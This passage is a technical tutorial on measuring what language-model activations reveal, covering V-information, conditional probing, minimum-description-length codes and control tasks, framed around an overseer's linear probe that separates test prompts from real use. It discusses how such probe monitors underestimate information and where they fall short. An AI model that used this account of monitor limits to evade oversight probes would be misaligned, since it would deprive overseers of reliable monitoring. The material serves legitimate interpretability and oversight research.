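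Most researchers report held-out loss, as the overseer did. This tends to underestimate V-information, because a probe trained on a limited sample is rarely the best in its family. Using the lowest loss on the training texts tends to overestimate it. With 4,096 unrestricted weights, that loss is zero, which gives a useless upper estimate of 1 bit. For nonlinear probes, training may not find the best fit to the sample.

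Overfitting shows up earlier in estimated V-information, measured in bits, than in accuracy. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) trained four language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models became less certain of correct answers long before they started getting them wrong, so after ten passes through the training data, their held-out accuracy was only slightly below its peak, but their estimated V-information was at its lowest.

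### Variance explained

For a label that is a number, such as a reviewer's rating of how realistic a text is, V-information can reduce to a familiar statistic. Let each member of the family predict a Gaussian whose mean is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and whose variance is fixed at ½. The loss in nats is then the squared error plus a constant, and the constant cancels when we subtract:

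I_V(A → Y) = Var(Y) − Var(Y − prediction) = R² · Var(Y)

R² is the share of the rating's variance that the best linear prediction explains.

The result depends on the units of the ratings. If the ratings run from 0 to 100 with a variance of 400 and R² is 0.6, this family extracts 240 nats. If the overseer rescales them to a variance of 1, it extracts only 0.6 nats. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026), on forecasting from text and numbers, avoids this problem by using R². If the reader can fit the variance too, V-information is instead −½ log₂(1 − R²), which is 0.66 bits in this example on any scale.

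This is the joint-Gaussian formula that earlier gave an impossible 1.66 bits of mutual information about a yes-or-no label. As V-information for Gaussian predictors, 1.66 bits is correct, because these predictors don't restrict the label to two values and so can start with more than one bit of uncertainty to remove.

### Two probes, two correct answers

Suppose the overseer now trains a probe with one hidden layer of 64 units on the same activations, and it removes 0.80 bits of uncertainty on the final test set, compared with 0.65 for the linear probe. The two results are consistent because they are estimates for different families of probes, and both are below the 0.9 bits that the activations hold in the greetings example. If the estimates are accurate, a small network can extract about 0.15 bits more than any weighted sum can.

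Suppose a colleague used the larger probe and reported 0.80 bits for layer 20, while the overseer had 0.65 bits for layer 30. They could not tell which layer makes the distinction easier to read without knowing that their probes differed. Describing a probe only as "a neural network" would be too vague, since V-information for very wide networks is close to the mutual information. The overseer should therefore report the number of hidden units, any limit on the weights and how the activation was prepared.

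In principle, a larger family of probes can't extract less information than a smaller one, but its estimate can easily be lower. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compared linear and two-layer probes on language-model activations, in tests that included predicting mathematical misconceptions. The two-layer probe scored lower in 11 of 12 comparisons and was never more than 0.012 better on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper takes this as a sign that the information is linearly accessible, but notes that a larger probe may just overfit with 565 examples.

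*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) probed CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, for spatial relations. A probe with two hidden layers did better than a linear probe on CLIP's early layers, but the advantage disappeared by layer 10. On vectors that recorded only which words a caption contained, the larger probe scored 0.218 and the linear probe 0.359. The larger probe could have represented something close to the linear solution, so it must have failed to learn it. An overseer who finds a lower score for a larger family of probes should suspect the training before drawing conclusions about the activations.

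### What activations add to a baseline

Much of what a probe extracts may be obvious from the text. Suppose that a linear classifier on simple word counts removes 0.40 bits of the overseer's uncertainty. The usual comparison subtracts this from the probe's 0.65 bits and attributes the remaining 0.25 to the activations. But this understates what the activations add if they make some of the information in the word counts hard to read. In an extreme case, activations that held only information missing from the word counts could score below the baseline and appear to add nothing.

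Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed giving the baseline to both probes. One is trained on the baseline B and the activation side by side, and the other on B with zeros in place of the activation. The difference in their losses estimates

I_V(A → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | A, B)

If the overseer's combined probe removes 0.72 bits, the activations add 0.32 bits to the word counts, not 0.25.

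Hewitt and colleagues tested this on ELMo, a 2018 model with one layer of fixed word vectors and two layers that use context. They used linear probes and took the word vectors as the baseline. The figures are in bits.

| Property | Layer 1, simple difference | Layer 2, simple difference | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
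| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

By simple subtraction, layer 2 seemed to have a fifth less information about parts of speech than layer 1. Half of that gap disappeared with the conditional measure, so about half of what layer 2 had lost was information that the word itself already gave away. In RoBERTa, a 2019 transformer with twelve layers, the part-of-speech information that came from context likewise lasted into much deeper layers than the simple difference suggested. (The conditional figure can't truly be lower than the simple difference, because the combined probe could ignore the baseline. The 0.17 for sentiment must therefore reflect estimation error.)

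Conditional V-information can also exceed the V-information from the activation alone. In the agreement example, a small nonlinear probe extracts 0 bits from a₂ alone, but 1 bit when it also has a₁.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) relies more heavily on such baselines. It gave models long sequences from 40 random processes, each driven by a hidden state, and used linear probes to recover an ideal observer's beliefs about that state. A probe could reach a high R² even if the model tracked only next-token probabilities, so the paper measured how far R² exceeded that of controls. This surplus matched theoretical predictions, including a surplus of zero for one process in which the beliefs are a linear function of the next-token probabilities.

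Garg compares a score with both a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg uses R² and accuracy, but the calculation also works in bits. With a floor of 0.40 bits and a ceiling of 0.90 bits, the overseer's linear probe recovers half of the 0.50 bits between them.

Published probes read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy, but a classifier that saw only short sequences of text from the conversations reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal these attributes, so the scores don't establish whether the model represents them. The evidence from truth probes is stronger. A text classifier also reached 97% to 99% accuracy on statements that compare two numbers,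 but when Garg trained it on those statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to chance, whereas the published probes reached 97%.

Knowing the ceiling matters most when the data change. In small transformers that Garg trained to combine the results of several studies, the gain from conditional probing fell from 0.58 to 0.31 when the studies became noisier. The ceiling, which is the total available to a linear reader, also fell from 0.62 to 0.33, so the activations still provided about 95% of it.

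Researchers can also run the baseline test on a dataset before probing a model. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) found that a small language model could extract 0.649 bits about whether tweets were hateful or offensive, and 0.563 bits from a list of offensive words alone. They treat anything under 0.01 bits as zero because estimates can be slightly above or below the true value.

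### Scores for single texts

V-information is an average, and Ethayarajh and colleagues showed how to split it into a score for each example. They train one predictor with the input (g′) and one without it (g), then compare the probabilities that the two give to the correct label:

PVI(a → y) = log₂ g′[a](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

Averaging pointwise V-information (PVI) over held-out examples gives the estimate of V-information. Without the activation, the overseer's reader assigns every label a probability of 0.5. A text's PVI is then 0.93 bits if the probe assigns the correct label a probability of 0.95, and −2.32 bits if the probe assigns it only 0.1.

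A negative score means that the reader would have done better without the activation, though its answer may still be right. For example, if 90% of texts are from real use and the probe gives one of them a 0.7 probability of being from real use, its answer is right but its score is −0.36 bits. Very low scores are often worth checking because the label may be wrong. On a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the lowest scores that Ethayarajh and colleagues found included −3.5 bits for "Cynthia chewed.", which was labelled ungrammatical. They concluded that some of these low-scoring examples were mislabelled.

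Scores for single examples also depend on the reader. Different models' scores had a correlation above 0.8 when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and between 0.40 and 0.65 on the grammar dataset, which contained less usable information.

The average PVI of a subset can differ from the subset's V-information. Each of the overseer's 40 sources contains only tests or only real use, so the label doesn't vary within a source and V-information there is zero. A source's average PVI can still be 0.9 bits, because the predictors were trained on all the sources together. These averages help identify sources where the probe fails. If one benchmark averages −1.5 bits while the others are near 0.8, the probe is confidently wrong about that benchmark, which can't be seen from the overall figure of 0.65.

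### Choosing the family

The choice of family strongly affects the result, so critics of V-information can fairly ask why linear probes should be the standard. Hewitt and colleagues treat each family as a hypothesis about how a model stores a property, without naming a correct one. This is reasonable for exploration but doesn't help an overseer who has to pick a family.

For practical oversight, it is usually best to measure with the tool that the overseer will actually run. If the planned monitor is a linear probe, the relevant figure is 0.65 bits, even if a more powerful reader could extract more. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, used this approach to check whether a model still held information about data that its developers had tried to remove. They trained two logistic-regression probes, one on the original model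 and one on the altered model, to identify the removed texts while giving matching predictions. The label's entropy minus the probes' average loss estimates the information that both models share. They found that much of this information remained even when tests of the models' output suggested that the removal had succeeded.

The estimate is a lower bound, so a high value is a clear warning. A low value is much weaker evidence of safety, because an attacker could use a stronger reader.

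To measure what the model itself could use, its own later components are a more natural choice of reader. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have the same form as the component that receives the activations. An attention head, for instance, scores every pair of words, so they built a probe that does the same and trained it to recover each sentence's grammatical tree. They estimated that English sentences contain 31.2 bits about their trees on average. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, while an earlier, more restricted design extracted about 23 and so understated what an attention head could extract.

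Matching the component still doesn't show that the model uses the information. When Pimentel and colleagues examined BERT's attention heads, none of them produced weights that closely resembled the trees. V-information describes the best reader in the family, whereas a trained model contains one particular reader. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example in which two systems receive a signal with 1 bit of V-information about the answer, but one is always right and the other is wrong half the time.

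The reader can also be a component of the model itself, used without further training. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the model's own output stage to the activations of earlier layers in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, and measured how well this predicted an answer given in the prompt. The score rose through the middle layers, then levelled off or fell. Because the reader is fixed, a fall may mean only that the later layers store the answer in a form that the output stage reads less well. But amplifying the activations at a well-chosen layer raised Llama2-7B's share of exactly correct answers on one dataset from 54% to 75%, so the model had evidently not been fully using the prompt.

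A researcher with no particular reader in mind can report a curve instead of a single number. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) trained probes of many sizes and plotted accuracy against complexity, keeping only those that no other probe beat on both. They argued that either extreme alone gives absurd results, because the most accurate probe measures little more than what the text contains, while the simplest probes favour a code that only gives each word its own number. Such a code does well because a word's identity is usually enough to guess its part of speech. On the harder task of recovering a sentence's whole grammatical structure, the curves for BERT and similar models were far above those for fixed word vectors.

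The overseer's curve would start at 0 bits for a reader that ignores the activation, pass through 0.65 bits for linear probes and 0.80 for probes with 64 hidden units, and level off at or below 0.90. Its shape depends on how the overseer measures complexity. The rank of a probe's weight matrix measures complexity only for linear probes, and penalties on the weights can be adjusted to favour almost any design. *Pareto Probing* therefore also measures how well a probe can memorise shuffled labels, which allows comparisons between probes of any kind.

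## Measuring how hard the concept is to learn from the activations

V-information describes the best probe in a family, regardless of how many labelled texts are needed to find it. That number matters because labels are expensive, and because a concept that a probe can learn from 100 examples is plainer in the activations than one that takes 100,000. Minimum description length (MDL) probing combines how well a probe predicts and how hard it is to learn into a single number, the codelength, measured in bits. Voita and Titov (2020) introduced the method in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, where they explained it as a problem of sending a message.

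### Sending labels to someone who has the activations

Suppose a colleague has the activations of the overseer's 1,600 training texts but not the labels, and the overseer wants to send the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, this takes 1 bit per label, or 1,600 bits.

If both have the same probe, the overseer can use short codes for labels to which the probe gives a high probability. A label with a probability of 0.95 takes log₂(1/0.95) = 0.07 bits, and one with a probability of 0.1 takes 3.32 bits. The whole message is at most 1 bit longer than the probe's total log loss on those labels. Nobody actually sends the message, since only its length matters.

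The colleague doesn't have the probe, so a fair count has to include the bits needed to send it. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit even random labels, so once the colleague had the weights, sending the 1,600 labels would take almost no additional bits. But sending the weights at 16 bits each would take 65,536 bits, about 41 times as many as sending the labels directly.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains that a family of probes doesn't determine a code by itself, so agreeing on a family doesn't settle the length of the message. A universal code solves this by turning the whole family into a single set of predictions that makes the message nearly as short as if the best-fitting probe had been known from the start. Voita and Titov used two codes, one that directly counts the bits needed to describe the weights and one that avoids sending the weights.

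### The variational code

The first code takes three steps:

1. The overseer and the colleague agree on the form of the probe and on a prior α, a probability distribution over its weights.
2. The overseer trains a second distribution over the weights, β, instead of a single value for each weight.
3. The codelength is the cost of the weights plus the average cost of the labels:

L = D(β‖α) + average over weights θ drawn from β of Σ log₂(1/p_θ(yᵢ | aᵢ))

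Training minimises this sum. The first term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from earlier, and it is small if β stays close to the prior.

Suppose the prior for a weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If β gives the weight a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight takes 3.3 bits to describe. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes only 1.2 bits, because its value is less precise. A weight whose distribution is the same as the prior takes no bits, but its random value adds noise to the predictions, so the labels take more bits. Training therefore makes a weight precise only if this saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the weight.

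The bits-back argument justifies the discount for vague weights. The overseer has to pick exact weights from β at random, and can use the bits of some other message to make the choice. Once the colleague has all the labels, they can work out β, and from it which bits the overseer used. The colleague has then received the other message too, so its length can be subtracted from the total.

Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours weights near zero, so training also removed neurons that the probe didn't need. The disadvantage of this code is that researchers have to rewrite the probe and its training to use distributions over weights.

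### The online code

The second code, also called the prequential code, works with an ordinary probe:

1. The overseer and the colleague agree on the probe's form, the training algorithm, the random seed and where each block of labels ends.
2. The overseer sends the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels.
3. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
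4. The overseer uses this probe to send the next block. They return to step 3 until all the labels have been sent.

If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂ and so on, up to t_S = N, the codelength is

L = t₁ log₂ K + Σ over i from 1 to S−1 of [total log loss on labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ of the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels]

The overseer never has to send the probe's weights, because the colleague can train an identical probe. The difficulty of learning the concept still adds to the total number of bits, since a probe that has seen few labels predicts badly and the next block then takes more bits to send.

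Suppose the overseer ends the blocks at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 labels, and compares the chosen layer with a second one.

| Labels in the block | Probe trained on | Chosen layer: bits per label | Chosen layer: total bits | Second layer: bits per label | Second layer: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.80 | 80 | 0.95 | 95 |
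| 201–400 | 200 | 0.60 | 120 | 0.80 | 160 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.45 | 180 | 0.60 | 240 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.38 | 304 | 0.38 | 304 |
| All | | | 784 | | 899 |

Encoding the labels takes 784 bits with a probe on the chosen layer and 1,600 bits without a probe. The ratio, 2.04, is called the compression. With a probe on the second layer, the labels take 899 bits, a compression of 1.78. Both probes reach the same loss in the last block, so comparing final losses would show no difference between the layers. The shorter codelength at the chosen layer shows that a probe learns the distinction from fewer texts there.

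Voita and Titov point out that the expected saving can't exceed the mutual information, so the saving also gives a lower bound on it. The overseer saved 816 bits on 1,600 labels, which gives a bound of 0.51 bits per text. This is weaker than the 0.65 bits from the final probe because the average includes the early probes.

To measure how many bits are due to learning, we can subtract the code length the labels would have with the final probe from their total code length. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this difference as the area between the falling loss curve and its final level. The overseer's final probe has a held-out loss of 0.35 bits per label, so it would encode 1,600 new labels in 560 bits, and the other 224 bits of the total are due to learning. If the second layer's final loss is also 0.35, learning accounts for 339 bits of its total, about 50% more.

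### Results on ELMo

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, the three-layer model from 2018. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and predicted each word's part of speech from 45 options, using about 950,000 labelled words. They compared this with a control task in which every distinct word had a random tag, so a probe could do well only by memorising words. Each pair of figures in the table gives the real task first and the control task second.

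| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real and random tags were less than six percentage points apart, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits to send. At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, but they still took 75% more bits. Word vectors identify words very well, so a large probe can memorise a tag for each word, but it needs a lot of data to do so.

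The variational code also showed how large a probe each task needed. At layer 1, training cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real task, and to 272 and 260 for the control task.

Codelength was also less sensitive than accuracy to the design of the probe. Voita and Titov tried ten designs, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, eight of the ten probes were more accurate on the control task's random tags than on the real task, but the real task had the shorter codelength in all ten. At layer 1, the real task's online codelength stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits, while the control task's ranged from 477 to 790. The ranking was therefore much more stable than the size of the gap. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but it did not change their ranking by codelength in any of five runs.

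These designs were all small neural networks that Voita and Titov trained with the same optimiser and learning rate. The results are therefore weak evidence of how codelength would change with a different kind of probe or training.

A second experiment used a version of ELMo with random weights everywhere above the word vectors. At layer 1, accuracy on parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online codelength rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. These totals are higher than in the first experiment because the dataset was larger. For labelling phrases, the codelength rose from 570 to 1,081 kilobits, close to the 1,149 for word vectors alone. Training therefore made phrase structure much easier to learn from the activations, while the random layers helped very little.

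Voita and Titov concluded that the two codes agree, which is mostly right. But the codes disagreed at layer 2 on the task of judging whether two expressions refer to the same thing. The online code was shorter for the trained model than for the random one (55 kilobits against 65), while the variational code was slightly shorter for the random model (54.3 against 56.8). The codes also ranked layers 1 and 2 differently for named entities and for relations between words. In an earlier study of image classifiers, Blier and Ollivier found that the variational code was far longer than the online one. An overseer should probably not rely on small differences that appear in only one of the codes.

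### What a codelength depends on

A codelength depends on the dataset and training procedure as well as the activations. Most obviously, sending more labels takes more bits, so researchers often report compression instead, but compression also changes with the number of labels. If the overseer had stopped at 800 labels, the chosen layer would have needed 480 bits, a compression of 1.67. If the overseer had instead added 1,600 labels to the full dataset, at 0.35 bits each, the total would have been 1,344 bits and the compression 2.38. If the loss then stayed at 0.35 as more labels were added, compression would approach 1/0.35 = 2.86. With enough data, the early blocks contribute little to the codelength, which then measures little more than the final loss.

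The block schedule matters most for small datasets. If the overseer had sent the first 400 labels without a probe, the total would have been 884 bits instead of 784. The size of the first block also limits compression. Even if a probe learned the concept perfectly from the first 100 texts, those labels would take 100 bits, so compression could not exceed 16. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, which allows a compression of up to 1,000.

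When labels are unbalanced, compression can be high even if the activations contain no information about them. If 90% of the 1,600 texts came from real use, a code based only on this frequency would need about 750 bits. Relative to a baseline of 1 bit per label, its compression would be 2.13, higher than the 2.04 the overseer achieved with an even split. The baseline for unbalanced labels should therefore be their entropy rather than log₂ K.

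The length of the variational code depends directly on the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the weight that took 3.3 bits to encode would take 5.9. A probe with 50 such weights would take about 300 bits instead of 170, and that increase is larger than the difference between the overseer's two layers. The online code has no explicit prior, but the starting weights, the learning rate and any penalty on large weights act as an implicit one.

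The training procedure also matters more than for a single held-out loss, because it has to work well on 100 labels as well as on 800. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a probe trained on 100 texts can easily be so overconfident that encoding the next block takes more than 1 bit per label. The overseer should calibrate each probe, but only with labels that the colleague already has. If the overseer used all 800 development texts to choose the penalty for the first probe, the code would depend on 800 labels without counting the bits needed to send them.

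Choosing among many settings adds few bits by comparison. Suppose the overseer tries 100 training settings from a list agreed in advance and uses the one with the shortest code. Telling the colleague which one it used takes only 6.6 bits.

The order of the texts also matters. If the overseer shuffles the texts from the 20 training sources, the probe can save bits by recognising a source from an earlier block. To measure how easily the concept carries over to new sources, the overseer should send whole sources at a time, with texts from both tests and real use in every block. This makes the blocks coarser, for example ending after 2, 4, 10 and 20 sources. Averaging over several random orders also helps, because the first few sources may be unusually easy or hard.

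### Fixing the loss instead of the sample size

Which layer comes out best can change with the sample size. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which each input is a string of random bits, and the label is whether a fixed, hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. The two representations are the label with occasional errors and the raw string.

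Suppose the string has 100 bits and the first representation is wrong 10% of the time. The first representation is useful almost immediately, but every label adds about 0.469 bits to its code, no matter how many examples the learner has seen. The raw string is useless until the learner has seen 100 suitably different examples, after which it can solve a system of equations for the hidden subset and predict every label perfectly. After 100 labels, the code is about 47 bits long for the first representation and 100 bits long for the raw string. After 1,600 labels, the lengths are about 750 and 100 bits. The raw string's code becomes the shorter one at around 213 labels.

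The same thing happened with ELMo. For parts of speech, Whitney and colleagues found that layer 0 had the shortest code with 461 labelled examples, 12% shorter than layer 1's. With 474,838 examples, layer 0 had the longest code, and layer 1's was 43% shorter.

Whitney and colleagues proposed choosing a target loss, ε, and measuring what it takes to reach it. Their first measure, surplus description length, adds up only the part of each label's expected cost that exceeds the target:

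SDL(ε) = Σ over n of max(0, expected loss after n labels − ε)

With a target of 0.40 bits, the overseer's chosen layer has a surplus of 60 + 40 + 40 + 20 = 160 bits, and the second layer has 60 + 55 + 80 + 80 = 275 bits. The last block adds nothing to either total because its loss is below the target. If the loss stays below the target, more labelled texts would not change either total.

The second measure, ε sample complexity, is the number of labels needed to reach the target. With a target of 0.50 bits, the overseer's chosen layer needs at most 400 labels and the second layer at most 800, based on the sizes tested. Testing intermediate sizes would give more exact figures.

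Both measures can also show that there isn't enough data. If the overseer needed a loss of 0.30 bits, neither layer would have reached it, and the overseer could only report the chosen layer's surplus as more than 304 bits. In the ELMo experiment, no layer reached a loss of 0.1 with 461 examples, so the measures gave only lower bounds. With the full dataset, layer 1 reached that loss after about 238,000 labels and layer 2 after about 475,000, while layer 0 never did.

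Setting a target means choosing a loss instead of a sample size, and that choice can change the ranking too. In the example with the hidden subset, a target of 0.5 bits favours the noisy label, which meets it almost at once, while a target of 0.1 bits favours the raw string, because the noisy label can never meet it. But an overseer can base a target on what a monitor needs, whereas the sample size often depends on how many labels were available. For research comparisons, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs and using its loss as the target. They acknowledge that their measures still depend on the probe and how it is trained.

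Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, proposed a version that needs no target. They multiply the final held-out loss by the number of training labels and subtract the product from the online codelength. For the overseer's chosen layer, this gives the 224 bits calculated above.

The loss needs to be held out so that the measure counts only what helps with new texts. Voita and Titov had estimated the number of bits needed to describe the probe in a similar way, but from the final probe's loss on the labels already sent. If the labels were random and the probe had memorised all 1,600, its loss on them would be zero, so their method would attribute about 1,600 bits to the probe for what it had memorised. On new texts, the loss would be at least 1 bit per label, and excess description length would be about zero if the probe stayed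 calibrated.

### Bayesian mutual information

Pimentel and Cotterell's reader, who starts with a prior belief and learns from labelled examples, leads to a measure for each amount of data. Pimentel and Cotterell define Bayesian mutual information after N examples as

I(A → Y | N examples) = H(Y | N examples) − H(Y | A, N examples)

Each term is the cross-entropy of a predictor trained on those N examples. The first predictor uses only the label frequencies, while the second also uses the activation.

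If the first reader already knows that the split is even, the overseer can read the values off the earlier table. For the chosen layer, the information is 0.20 bits after 100 labels, 0.40 after 200, 0.55 after 400, 0.62 after 800 and 0.65 after all 1,600. For the second layer, the first four values are 0.05, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.62. The 816 bits that the online code saved are the sum of these values over the labels in each block. Unlike that total, the curve shows where two layers differ.

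A reader with a wrong prior belief can get negative information from an input. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but the reader initially believes that they match two times out of three. Without seeing the first coin, the reader gives each side of the second a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. After seeing the first coin, the reader gives a match a probability of 2/3, and the average loss rises to 1.085 bits. The Bayesian mutual information is therefore 1 − 1.085 = −0.085 bits, although the true mutual information is zero.

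As the number of examples grows, the measure approaches mutual information if the reader's family of predictors includes the true probabilities, and V-information if it doesn't. But codelength grows without limit, because each new label adds to it unless the activation fully determines that label. Whitney and colleagues described surplus description length as bounded even when the target is the true remaining entropy. Pimentel and Cotterell showed that with this target it also grows without limit for probes with continuous weights, because determining the weights more and more exactly takes more and more bits. Setting the target slightly above the best achievable loss keeps surplus description length bounded, because the probe's loss eventually falls below the target.

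Pimentel and Cotterell measured these curves at 50 dataset sizes in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. For English parts of speech, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, made information available fastest. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT did about as well as fastText's fixed word vectors. Random word vectors made information available much more slowly, but with enough English data they came close to fastText. The theory predicts this, because both kinds of vector identify the word and so have the same mutual information with its part of speech.

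Their probes were only approximately Bayesian, because they used the single most probable set of weights instead of averaging over all plausible weights. This probably made the probes more overconfident when trained on few examples, and may explain part of the negative information found in those cases.

### Recent uses

The online code is now more common than the variational code in this kind of work, probably because it needs only an ordinary probe. In *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, Astrach and Pinter (2025) used it to study small transformers that turn a dictionary form such as "hug" into an inflected form such as "hugged". They trained models on seven languages and probed them for features of speech sounds, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate.

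Features that depend on one sound were easy to learn from the vectors for single sounds. Vowel and consonant length in Hungarian had the highest compression of all the languages and features in that test. Vowel harmony is a rule that requires all the vowels in a word to share a feature. In Turkish and Hungarian, it showed up clearly only in the output of the encoder, which combines information from the whole word. With shuffled labels, compression was always below 1, so the probes gained nothing from memorising.

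Two details make the exact scores hard to interpret. Astrach and Pinter used each example three times to enlarge the dataset, so a probe may already have trained on a copy of an example it had to predict. They also weighted the loss to give rare labels more influence, which is a reasonable way to handle unbalanced labels but means the total is no longer the length of a message.

In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) applied the online code to Chronos-Bolt, an Amazon model that forecasts time series. They gave it pure sine waves between 2 and 250 Hz and tested whether linear probes could tell higher frequencies from lower ones in progressively narrower bands. They updated one probe continually, mixing in older examples, instead of retraining it for every block. The decoder's internal layers preserved information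 about frequency.

They reported the share of bits saved, 1 − L/L_uniform, which would be 0.51 for the overseer's chosen layer. They chose this measure because raw codelength depends on the number of examples, but so does the share saved, which for the overseer would be 0.40 with 800 labels and 0.58 with 3,200. A narrow band contains fewer frequencies and so probably fewer examples, which could lower its score even if the distinction were equally easy to learn.

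The method also works on inputs other than activations. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), Sun, Atanasova and colleagues studied explanations that score each word of a prompt by how much it influenced the answer. They gave five language models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training. They then used a probe to predict from the five highest scores whether a model had answered from the passage or from memory. They measured the average online codelength per answer because they considered their estimate of mutual information prone to overfitting.

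The two measures showed similar trends. The best method, which removes one word at a time and measures the effect, typically eliminated about 20% of the uncertainty about where the answer came from. Two widely used methods, based on gradients and attention, eliminated about 9%. When there were two passages and the probe had to predict which one the model had used, a method that first identifies the most influential attention head did best, eliminating about 25% of the uncertainty.

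Donoway and colleagues use excess description length to test whether fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) brings out an ability that a language model already has or teaches it a new one. In either case, the model may fail at the task before fine-tuning. If it already has the ability, a few examples should be enough to bring it out, and the excess should be small relative to the improvement. This distinction matters for safety because someone with little data or money could unlock a dangerous ability that the model already has.

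The paper supports this idea with proofs and simplified examples, and refers to a companion paper for experiments. One example shows that a model may first have to learn the format of an answer, such as starting with "The answer is", and the bits this takes have nothing to do with the ability itself. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the bits for the words that contain the answer.

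## Separating what the probe learned from what the activations hold

The overseer trained the linear probe on 1,600 labelled texts, so the probe's success may come partly from those labels and not only from the activations. The probe may have overfitted to patterns found only in the training texts. Or it may have memorised associations that also hold in new texts, such as which words or sources go with which label. Loss on held-out texts can reveal overfitting but not this kind of memorisation, which lowers the held-out loss too.

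### Overfitting and memorised tables

A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit random labels on 1,600 texts. Fitting them only requires a total of +1 for each text labelled a test and −1 for each text labelled real use, which gives 1,600 equations with 4,097 unknowns (the weights and the constant b). These equations have a solution for any set of labels unless some of the activations are exact combinations of others. A training accuracy of 100% is therefore no evidence about the concept. Even with 8,000 texts, the probe could still fit most random labellings perfectly.

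Researchers often shuffle the labels and retrain their probes to confirm that the probes need real labels. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for 13 language models, with probes that classified the evidence in a prompt into three states. The probes were right 69% to 91% of the time with real labels and averaged 33.2%, about chance, with shuffled labels.

The shuffled-label test is easy to pass, because shuffling the training labels destroys their connection with the activations, so a probe can beat chance on new texts only by luck. The test mainly helps to catch faults in the procedure. Suppose the overseer trained a shuffled-label probe at each of 80 layers and reported the best accuracy on the 800 final texts. If the layers were independent, that accuracy would average about 54%, and the excess over 50% would come entirely from choosing the layer on the final test set.

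A memorised table of words and their labels is harder to detect. An activation usually identifies its word, so a probe trained to predict parts of speech can learn from the labels that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. Most words in new sentences also appeared in the training sentences, so the table still gives mostly correct answers, even if the model itself has never distinguished nouns from verbs.

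### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise such a table. Their control task for parts of speech gives each distinct word a random tag from the 45 real ones, drawn with roughly the real frequencies. The word keeps this tag wherever it occurs, in training and test sentences alike. The model can't have learned the random tags, so the probe has to learn them from the labels. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

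selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A second pair of tasks concerned grammatical structure. In the real task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on, as a subject depends on its verb. In the control task, each distinct word was randomly assigned one of three rules that applied in every sentence: choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last.

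Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on activations from the first context-sensitive layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 English sentences. The nonlinear probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer.

| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
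| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

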